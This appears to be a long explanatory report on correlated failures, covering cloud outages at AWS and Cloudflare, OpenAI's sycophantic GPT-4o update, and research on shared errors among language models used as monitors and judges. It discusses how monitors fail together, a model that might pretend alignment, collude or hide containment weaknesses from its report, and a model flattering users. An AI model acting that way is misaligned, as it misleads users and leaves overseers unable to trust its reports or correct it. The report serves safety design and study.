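Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions, each divided into zones that are meant to fail separately. On 19 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records.

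One program writes plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB's servers. Three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, put the plans into effect. The three updaters work independently, so that the others can continue if one fails. They collided as follows:

1. One updater confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into long delays.
2. Another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
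3. The slow updater, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The faster updater deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. DynamoDB's main DNS record in the region was left empty.
5. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the updaters could repair, so engineers had to do it.

Having three updaters protected DynamoDB against the loss of a zone, but it also made this failure possible because the updaters could collide with each other. Perrow had warned of such interactions between safeguards.

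Engineers restored the record in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. Part of the delay came from another safeguard, the health checks AWS uses to remove faulty load balancers, which spread traffic among servers. The checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, then removed working equipment because it seemed faulty. Engineers solved this by turning off the automatic failover. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way. A similar limit at Facebook could have kept some DNS sites reachable, although the services behind them would still have been down.

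The region's failure also disrupted other regions. Some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't run queries in any region because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Others couldn't sign in to the AWS management console in regions that were otherwise working. Customers who had spread their servers across regions would have had no easy way to discover these dependencies in advance.

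### A filter file that stopped the traffic

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. One of its safeguards is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the features to examine. In 2025, Cloudflare generated a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network.

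*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the new file exceeded the limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Traffic largely recovered at 14:30 UTC, three hours after the first errors.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this did not contain the damage, because any file from an updated part of the database went to the entire network. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, coincidentally went down too. The crew of Flight 855 had also looked for a single explanation for several failures and settled on the wrong cause.

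Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that had also failed. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching their own tools, some of which were behind its security products.

At the time of the November outage, Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the program that handles their traffic. The new version returned errors. The old one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked many human visitors.

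On 5 December, only the old program failed. Cloudflare (2025) recounts in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* that engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the protection gradually, but an internal testing tool did not work with the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the old program for years, and websites accounting for 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic went down for about 25 minutes. The new program, written in a different language, did not have the bug.

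Each program therefore did better in one of the two outages, and running both limited the damage each time. Two incidents at one company are too few to show how much such diversity usually helps, and Cloudflare was running both programs only because it was replacing one with the other.

### A model update that users liked

A company that hosts an AI model can change it for every user at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

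The update had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand had liked it. The expert testers were the only check that worked in a different way. Some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so the evaluations couldn't detect the problem, and the user trial may even have rewarded it, because people often enjoy agreement. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing whether that approval was a bad sign.

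Reversing the update was much easier than repairing CrowdStrike's damage, because OpenAI could replace the model on its own servers. But central hosting usually prevents users from keeping the previous version. Developers who build on a hosted model can sometimes choose a fixed, dated version, much as Falcon customers could stay one version behind.

Version control matters particularly when a monitor runs on the same model as the system it checks. Suppose an AI agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 task in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 10. One task in 10,000 then ends in an undetected violation. An update makes the model more sycophantic, so the agent now attempts a forbidden action in 1 task in 200, while the monitor accepts more excuses and misses half the attempts. Undetected violations rise 25-fold, to 1 task in 400. If the developer had kept the monitor on the old version,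 they would have risen only fivefold, to 1 in 2,000.

Keeping the monitor on an old version prevents one update from changing both the monitor and the model on the same day. The developer can also run the old monitor on the new model's output and look for a sudden change in what it flags. The monitor is still not independent, because both versions come from the same developer and probably behave alike in many ways.

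### When a filter goes down

Developers often run a safety filter as a separate service that checks a model's inputs or outputs. If the filter stops responding, the system can either stop too (failing closed) or continue without it (failing open). Failing closed preserves the protection, but every filter outage then stops the whole system.

Whether a system should stop or continue without its filter depends on what the filter is for. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Stopping blocks each harmful request but also refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful request does more damage than those refusals. That could easily be true for help with a biological weapon, but not for rude language.

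Attackers can change this calculation if they notice the outage or cause it. The share of harmful requests might then rise to 1 in 100, so 1,000 of every 100,000 requests would be harmful and get through. The break-even point would fall to about 100 refused requests for each harmful one. Designers who use the everyday rate assume that attacks and outages are independent, and that assumption is least likely to hold for the filters attackers most want to avoid.

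When a safeguard fails, its operator also has options between stopping everything (failing closed) and checking nothing (failing open). Since its 2025 outages, Cloudflare has made its systems keep the last working configuration when a new one is unreadable, which it calls failing stale. *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete* (Cloudflare, 2026) explains that the company chooses between failing open and failing closed, case by case, only if no earlier configuration is available. The operator of an AI filter could similarly keep an older or smaller filter as a backup on the same machines as the model. An AI agent could continue to read files while its monitor is down but wait before deleting anything or sending money.

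These arrangements work only if the system detects that the filter has failed. During the AWS outage, the company's support centre moved to another region as planned. It could also bypass the service that supplied account information if that service didn't respond. But the service returned invalid responses, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers. The bot scores of zero at Cloudflare caused a similar problem. Operators can catch some of these failures by regularly testing a filter on a few examples whose correct answers they already know.

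Shared hosting can also undermine filters that make different mistakes. If three filters each independently miss 1 in 10 harmful requests, together they miss 1 in 1,000. Suppose all three run at one cloud provider that is down 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and they let all requests through when they are down. The system then misses about 1 in 500 harmful requests, double the original rate.

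### How well the defences work

Releasing the update to a small group of machines before the rest, known as staged release, would have greatly limited the CrowdStrike failure. If the first group had been 1 percent of the machines, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The pause after the first group can be short when a fault causes crashes. Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November problem within three minutes of the first errors, and its alerts caught the December one three minutes after the change.

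Staged release is a weaker defence against faults that need an unusual trigger. CrowdStrike had staged the release of sensor 7.11, but the mismatch inside it caused no trouble until a rule used the 21st field, almost five months later. By then every customer had the defective sensor, and the rule file triggered the fault everywhere at once. Staging one kind of change gives little protection if another kind can reach the same software immediately. Cloudflare had the same gap, and now stages most of its configuration changes as it does new software.

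A small first group can also miss rare faults. If an update breaks 1 machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a machine, while a group of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. The group must also resemble the rest. In early 2026, a change to Cloudflare's public DNS service altered the order of records in its answers, which broke the service for some clients. A first group without those clients would have shown no problem. Even a large, representative group won't reveal a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy unless somebody measures for it.

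Separate update channels keep main and backup machines from changing at the same time. Before July 2024, a Falcon customer could run different sensor versions on its main and backup machines, but this gave no protection if both versions were 7.11 or later, because CrowdStrike sent both the same rule file. CrowdStrike now stages these files and lets customers decide when and where to install them. A customer could update its backups a day after its main machines. The backups would lack the latest protection for that day, which is usually a small risk compared with losing both sets of machines.

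People often recommend using a second provider after a cloud failure. InfoQ (2025) reported that the AWS outage prompted a debate about using several regions and about leaving the public cloud. Customers who had replicated their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to reach the copies in Northern Virginia. But the sign-in and Redshift failures also affected other regions, so customers need to test a second region with the first one cut off.

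A second AI company may not be an independent backup either. The Cloudflare outage affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), so a business that used one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both. A business that switches providers in an emergency may also have to rely on a model it hasn't tested with its own filters and instructions. Models made by different companies can share errors, however they are hosted.

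Local fallbacks worked best in these incidents. AWS customers' running servers stayed healthy throughout, even while nobody could reliably start new ones, so companies that already had enough servers running were much safer than those that planned to start more when needed. For the same reason, it is safer to keep recovery keys, instructions and a working login outside the system they are meant to restore. Cloudflare has built backup access for 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. If nobody practises using a fallback, it can stop working without anyone noticing, as a backup generator can.

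### Fast uniform patches or varied software

The main argument for sending updates to everyone immediately is that attackers move quickly. Once a flaw is public, a staged release leaves most machines exposed to it for longer. Uniform software is also easier to maintain, because engineers have to test and repair only one version. An organisation with several versions may neglect one, which then becomes the easiest to attack.

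Variety doesn't protect equally well against every kind of harm. Suppose a company has two systems, and each program it might use has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that attackers can exploit. The table compares using one program on both systems with using two programs whose flaws are independent:

| | Attackers can break into at least one system | Attackers can disable both |
|---|---|---|
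| Same program on both | 10% | 10% |
| Different programs | 19% | 1% |

Running different programs on two systems nearly doubles the risk of a secret being stolen if both systems hold it, because attackers need to break into only one. But it cuts the risk of a complete stoppage tenfold if either system can keep a hospital or an airline running. In practice the programs' flaws won't be fully independent, so both effects will be smaller.

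Speed also mattered less in these incidents than the general argument implies. CrowdStrike's file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, not to stop a known attack in progress. Cloudflare did have an urgent flaw to address in December, but it released the protection against that flaw in stages. The change that caused the outage took effect instantly and only turned off a testing tool. Pausing for fifteen minutes after updating a small first group would have done almost no harm in either case.

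Operators still need a way to act everywhere within seconds, for example to withdraw a dangerous update. But this emergency channel is itself a shared cause of failure, and it needs as much testing as the changes it carries. Cloudflare's instant change in December used a switch for disabling misbehaving rules. Engineers had used the switch many times, but never on that type of rule.

For most security updates, a short staged release keeps nearly all the benefit of speed and removes much of the danger of a crash. Changes to an AI model's behaviour need a longer one, because people may take days to notice them and may like them at first. The developer can also leave the monitor on its previous version until people who did not rely on the same tests have examined the new version.

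## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes, 2021 to 2026

A business that buys models from two AI companies has some protection if one of them releases a bad update, but none on a question that both models get wrong. Researchers worried about shared errors before chatbots became popular, mainly in hiring and lending, where many companies might screen applicants with the same algorithm. They called this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease could wipe out.

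*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a disaster. In the paper's model, employers choose in turn from the same applicants. If they all use one ranking, the second employer gets the applicant ranked second, and a mistake in the ranking affects both employers. An independent ranking would give the second employer a new assessment of the remaining applicants. Employers can therefore hire worse people overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one of them.

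In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that decision-makers whose systems share components tend to reject the same people. In their tests, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results depending on the method of adaptation.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers rely on the same algorithm, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. This conclusion doesn't carry over to safeguards. When every employer rejects a good applicant, someone else gets the job, which offsets part of the loss, but nothing offsets the harm from an attack that every monitor misses.

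### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose among the wrong answers at random |
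|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The most surprising pair of models came from Google and a smaller company, Writer. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The random baseline exaggerates the effect, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, chosen by 70, 20 and 10 percent of the models that get it wrong. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will then match 54 percent of the time, not the 33 percent that random choice would give.

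More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On HELM, when two models from different companies were both wrong, a typical pair gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. For pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated rate was about 74 percent. Better models may be better at ruling out implausible answers, which leaves only the most plausible wrong one. Even so, a second model that gives the same wrong answer as the first can't catch the error.

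Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews if the employers chose independently, compared with 75 percent if they all used the same model and about 20 percent if each used a model picked at random. Part of the increase over independent choice is legitimate, since some résumés are a poor fit for the job whoever reads them.

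Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Without a correction, two good models look alike simply because both are usually right. The measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of ten-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 0.1 percent, so chance agreement is 81.1 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.089/0.189, or 0.47. Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The full measure also uses the probability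 each model gives to every option, so two models whose probabilities differ only slightly count as nearly alike.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both sets of questions they used, similarity rose with accuracy.

In the same study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent. A monitor with this bias would be too lenient towards the models most like it.

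### Nine judges with about two votes

Developers often have several models vote on whether an output is acceptable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel gains from its size. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of *r* between pairs of them, it is:

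effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *k* independent measurements divides their variance by *k*, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by the effective number. A panel's effective number of votes falls from *k* when *r* is 0 to one when *r* is 1.

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. More judges would hardly help, but less correlated ones would:

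| Judges | Effective votes if *r* = 0.391 | Effective votes if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The nine AI judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on less than one pair. They were all wrong on 51. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

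Kohli found similar results with two other sets of sentences and with a task in which judges picked the better of two responses. The panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes each time, and the best single judge was more accurate than the panel. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and cut the effective votes to 1.94. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped.

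People seemed to do much better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten of each item's 100 human labels at random. The comparison also favours people because the most common human label was treated as correct, even if most people had misread the sentence, while the models' most common answer could be marked wrong. The study is strong evidence that the models' errors are correlated but weak evidence that people would make a better panel.

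### Two models that accept the same false claim

A monitor does the most harm when it accepts something it should reject. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim. It tests 15 models that anyone can download, using five datasets of true and false claims.

Measuring this normally requires knowing which claims are false, and in real use nobody may know. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum without that knowledge:

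1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. "61 is smaller than 72" goes with "61 is larger than 72".
2. Ask each model about the two claims separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims. One of those claims must be false, so the models have accepted the same false claim.
4. Divide by the total number of pairs. The true rate of shared false acceptance is at least this high.

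Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and that in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The method shows that the rate of shared errors is at least 6 percent, while the actual rate is 10 percent. It misses the other four pairs because, in each, at least one model gave consistent but wrong answers.

Gorbett and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the answers alone without assuming something about which claims are true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, their method caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which can still be wrong and are the ones a developer would most want to use. The guarantee can also fail if a claim's opposite is badly written, so that both are true or both are false.

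The researchers then tested the common advice to choose a monitor from a different model family, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared false acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

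The formula for two correlated layers explains why, since choosing a different family reduces only the part of joint failure that comes from correlation. The table uses the first type of probe and leaves out two families that had only one model each:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Both accept the false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

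The gain of about one point is small compared with the variation among individual pairs, which ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

Accuracy made a larger difference. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the models' own answers, shared false acceptance fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Nearly all of this drop came from the probes making fewer errors overall, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

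### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together, as the earlier three-layer example showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate directly. A system that always returns one of its models' answers is wrong whenever all the models are wrong, however well it chooses among them.

Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 percent. A simpler prediction, tested on random subsets of the models, was accurate for pairs but underestimated shared failures by more as the groups grew. This pattern would be expected if some problems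 make every model fail at once, just as the shared cause defeats every layer in the earlier model.

Seventeen is a small number of problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

The format of the questions matters too. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer choices, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. Guessing probably explains much of this difference. If 52 models guess independently, each with a one in four chance of being right, the probability that they all guess wrong is less than one in a million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer, although they are good at showing which wrong answers models share. Five AI judges graded the written answers,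 so errors the judges shared could have affected the count.

Chen also found that a vote among three models was on average 2 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models were similarly accurate, a vote among three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one. Using different models can therefore help, but not enough to make up for including a much weaker one.

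### Why the errors overlap

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for why models make the same mistakes, since developers all draw on much of the same public internet. Bommasani and colleagues have the clearest evidence for it, because they trained their own models and could control which data each one was trained on. Researchers can't repeat that test on commercial language models, because the developers keep most of their training data private.

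Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also trained their own models, on behalf of two insurers. They gave several algorithms the same data on Californian house prices, and every pair had positively correlated errors. Similar algorithms had the highest correlations, some above 0.7. Because every algorithm had the same data, the experiment shows the effect of similar algorithms better than the effect of shared data.

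Shared ancestry makes two models more likely to make the same mistakes, but usually only modestly. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more likely if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and in each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different families. Some ancestry may be hidden, since a developer can train a model on the output of another company's model.

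*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of model family. In that study, small models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 across models, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less. On three of the four datasets, averaging 14 or 15 models reduced their consistent errors by no more than 4 percent. If those errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced them nearly fourfold.

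Models may also become more alike in post-training, when developers teach them to follow instructions and behave as users want. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-trained models than among base models. The similarity between a Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions. The researchers suggest that developers used similar instruction data, but did not test this. The instruction-trained models may also have agreed more because they were better at answering in the required format.

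Almost all large language models use the transformer architecture. Goel and colleagues compared these with Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture might not be enough to make errors differ. Their figures are more encouraging than their conclusion. The instruction-trained Mamba model had a similarity of only 0.07 with Llama, less than half the Falcon transformer's similarity with Llama. But this is a single model, and its training may also have differed.

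Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, lists overlapping data, similar post-training and the shared transformer architecture as possible reasons why three models made similar forecasting errors, but does not test these explanations. For commercial models, all three remain conjectures, even where researchers have measured a correlation.

Developers can look for useful differences between models without knowing the cause. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. Two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Models whose answers differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on each of the ten sets of test questions, even after correcting for accuracy and differences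 in meaning.

The average correlation was a modest −0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variation between pairs. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen with this measure were wrong about a tenth less often than those by other groups of similar accuracy. That is a useful gain for a test that takes few resources, but much of the overlap in errors remains.

### How much difficulty explains

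Models might also fail together simply because some questions are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for independently written programs.

To estimate the size of this effect, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them, then calculated how accurate the panel would be if its judges made independent errors within each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the 22-point gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. In another test, Kohli randomly shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so most of the correlation did not come from difficulty as Kohli measured it.

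That qualification matters because Kohli measured difficulty for people, and a sentence that people find easy may still confuse most models. A measure based on how many models fail, closer to Eckhardt and Lee's, might explain much more. Coarse groups also hide differences within them. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, the share explained doubled to 13.5 percent, although at least 66 percent was still unexplained on every dataset. The 6.8 percent is therefore better read as a low estimate of difficulty's contribution.

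Goel and colleagues measured how difficult each question was for models by the share of models that answered it correctly. Similarity between models was about the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight rise for the hardest. This is good evidence that difficulty does not explain why more accurate models are more alike. It is less direct evidence about why models share errors at all.

Faulty answer keys are another possible explanation, since models that correctly answer a mislabelled question will all seem to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that flagged 5.5 percent of questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing them changed the average shared error by about 5 percent, so bad labels were not the main cause in that study. In Kohli's study, many sentence pairs had no clearly correct label, and the models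 may have shared a reasonable minority view. But the panel had only 1.99 effective votes when choosing the better response, a task with more definite answers.

The remedy depends on why the models make the same mistake. A model with different training might avoid a misconception that the others share, but it probably won't solve a problem that is too hard for every current model. For such problems, a developer needs another kind of check, such as running a program to see whether it works.

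### From test questions to safety

Most of these results come from exam-style questions, many of them multiple-choice. Spiro instead asked three older models to estimate the probabilities of 568 real-world outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research.

That figure overstates how much the models shared faults. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss each outcome by the same amount. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault.

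Correlation on test questions could understate or overstate how often monitors fail together. An attacker can keep trying until something gets past every monitor, which would make joint failures more common than results on fixed questions imply. But the judges in Kohli's panel all read the same text. Two monitors that see different evidence, such as an agent's reasoning and the files it changed, might share fewer errors than two models answering the same question.

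Some of the overlap seems to be general, since Tieman and Markou could use unrelated conversations to partly predict shared errors on tests. But the relationship was too weak to replace testing the monitors on the cases they will face, and such a test needs to be large. Chen found no question that every model missed among 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. As with ordinary software, showing that a group of monitors jointly misses fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 would take thousands of realistic attacks with no joint misses.

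## Whether layered AI safeguards share their weak points, 2025 to 2026

Two monitors that make the same mistakes on test questions will probably miss some of the same misbehaviour. But AI developers also train the model to behave well, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what it can access and have people review its work. Safeguards that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses than several models judging the same text.

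### What developers use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth from training to release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from other systems. Before and during use by its own staff, OpenAI tests whether a model pursues its developers' intended aims and monitors its behaviour closely. It adds safeguards against misuse on public release. Training runs for its most advanced models have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

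Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists similar layers for one Gemini 4 model, including training, safeguards that act while the model is in use, monitoring of accounts after launch, and AI control (monitoring and restricting a model in case it misbehaves). Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) adds probes, which read a model's internal activity, and notes that deploying them affected many parts of the company's infrastructure.

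These layers work differently, but each may depend on something that another layer also needs:

| Layer | What it does | What it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards the model for safe and honest behaviour | The written policy, and the test set for checking the result |
| Input and output filters | Block forbidden requests and answers | The policy, training data, base model and hosting |
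| Monitoring of reasoning | Checks what the model writes while it works on a task | The base model, and the training that shapes what the model writes |
| Probes | Look for warning signs in the model's internal activity | The monitored model itself, and hosting |
| Monitoring of actions | Checks the model's commands and their effects | The base model, and activity logs that isolation has to protect |
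| Isolation | Restricts which systems and data the model can reach | Hosting, and services that several sandboxes use |
| Human review | Has people judge the doubtful cases | The policy, and the monitors that choose the cases |

Eslamimehr (2026) warns in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards, that layers fail together if they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. The simplest example is an outage at one cloud provider that stops several filters.

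A gap in the written policy is harder to notice. Suppose the policy omits 2 percent of harmful requests, so all three layers miss them, and each layer independently misses 1 in 10 of the rest. About 2.1 percent of harmful requests get through. If the developer also used the policy to write the test set, only 0.1 percent will get through in testing, because the tests contain none of the requests the policy left out.

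Developers' published commitments offer little protection against such gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and concentrated on a few predefined categories. The scores reflect only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice. Google's 2026 report on Argon, for example, includes testing by outside organisations, which may not share the assumptions of Google's own staff.

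Human review is not an independent layer when the reviewer sees only the actions that a monitor flags. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 10 harmful actions and sends the rest to a reviewer, who wrongly approves 1 in 10 of those. Then 19 percent of harmful actions get through, made up of the 10 percent that the monitor misses and the 9 percent that the reviewer approves. Multiplying the two failure rates would wrongly give 1 percent. The reviewer can correct the monitor's false alarms but not its misses. Having people also check a random sample of unflagged actions would at least show how many harmful ones the monitor was missing.

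Several layers also depend on the model not acting against them. Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere, and monitoring its reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. These models may find weaknesses that people would overlook, but a model working against OpenAI could leave some out of its report. Fixed limits on what a model can reach depend less on its cooperation.

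Developers may also apply the same evidence to more than one model. Anthropic (2025) based a pilot report on the risk of sabotage mainly on its study of Claude Opus 4, and concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 was similar enough for the report to cover it too. Any mistake in the original study would therefore affect the case for both models.

### Seven methods and seven conditions

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different methods for making AI systems safe would fail in the same circumstances. They chose seven methods:

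- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
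- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, developers train a better system on the combined result, and the process repeats.

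They then considered seven conditions that might make these methods fail:

1. **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that a method involves.
2. **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
3. **Deception:** early in development, models start pretending to share their developers' aims.
4. **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine a method that uses one of them to check another.
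5. **Emergent misalignment:** further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other situations.
6. **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
7. **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table shows which methods Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to each condition:

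| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
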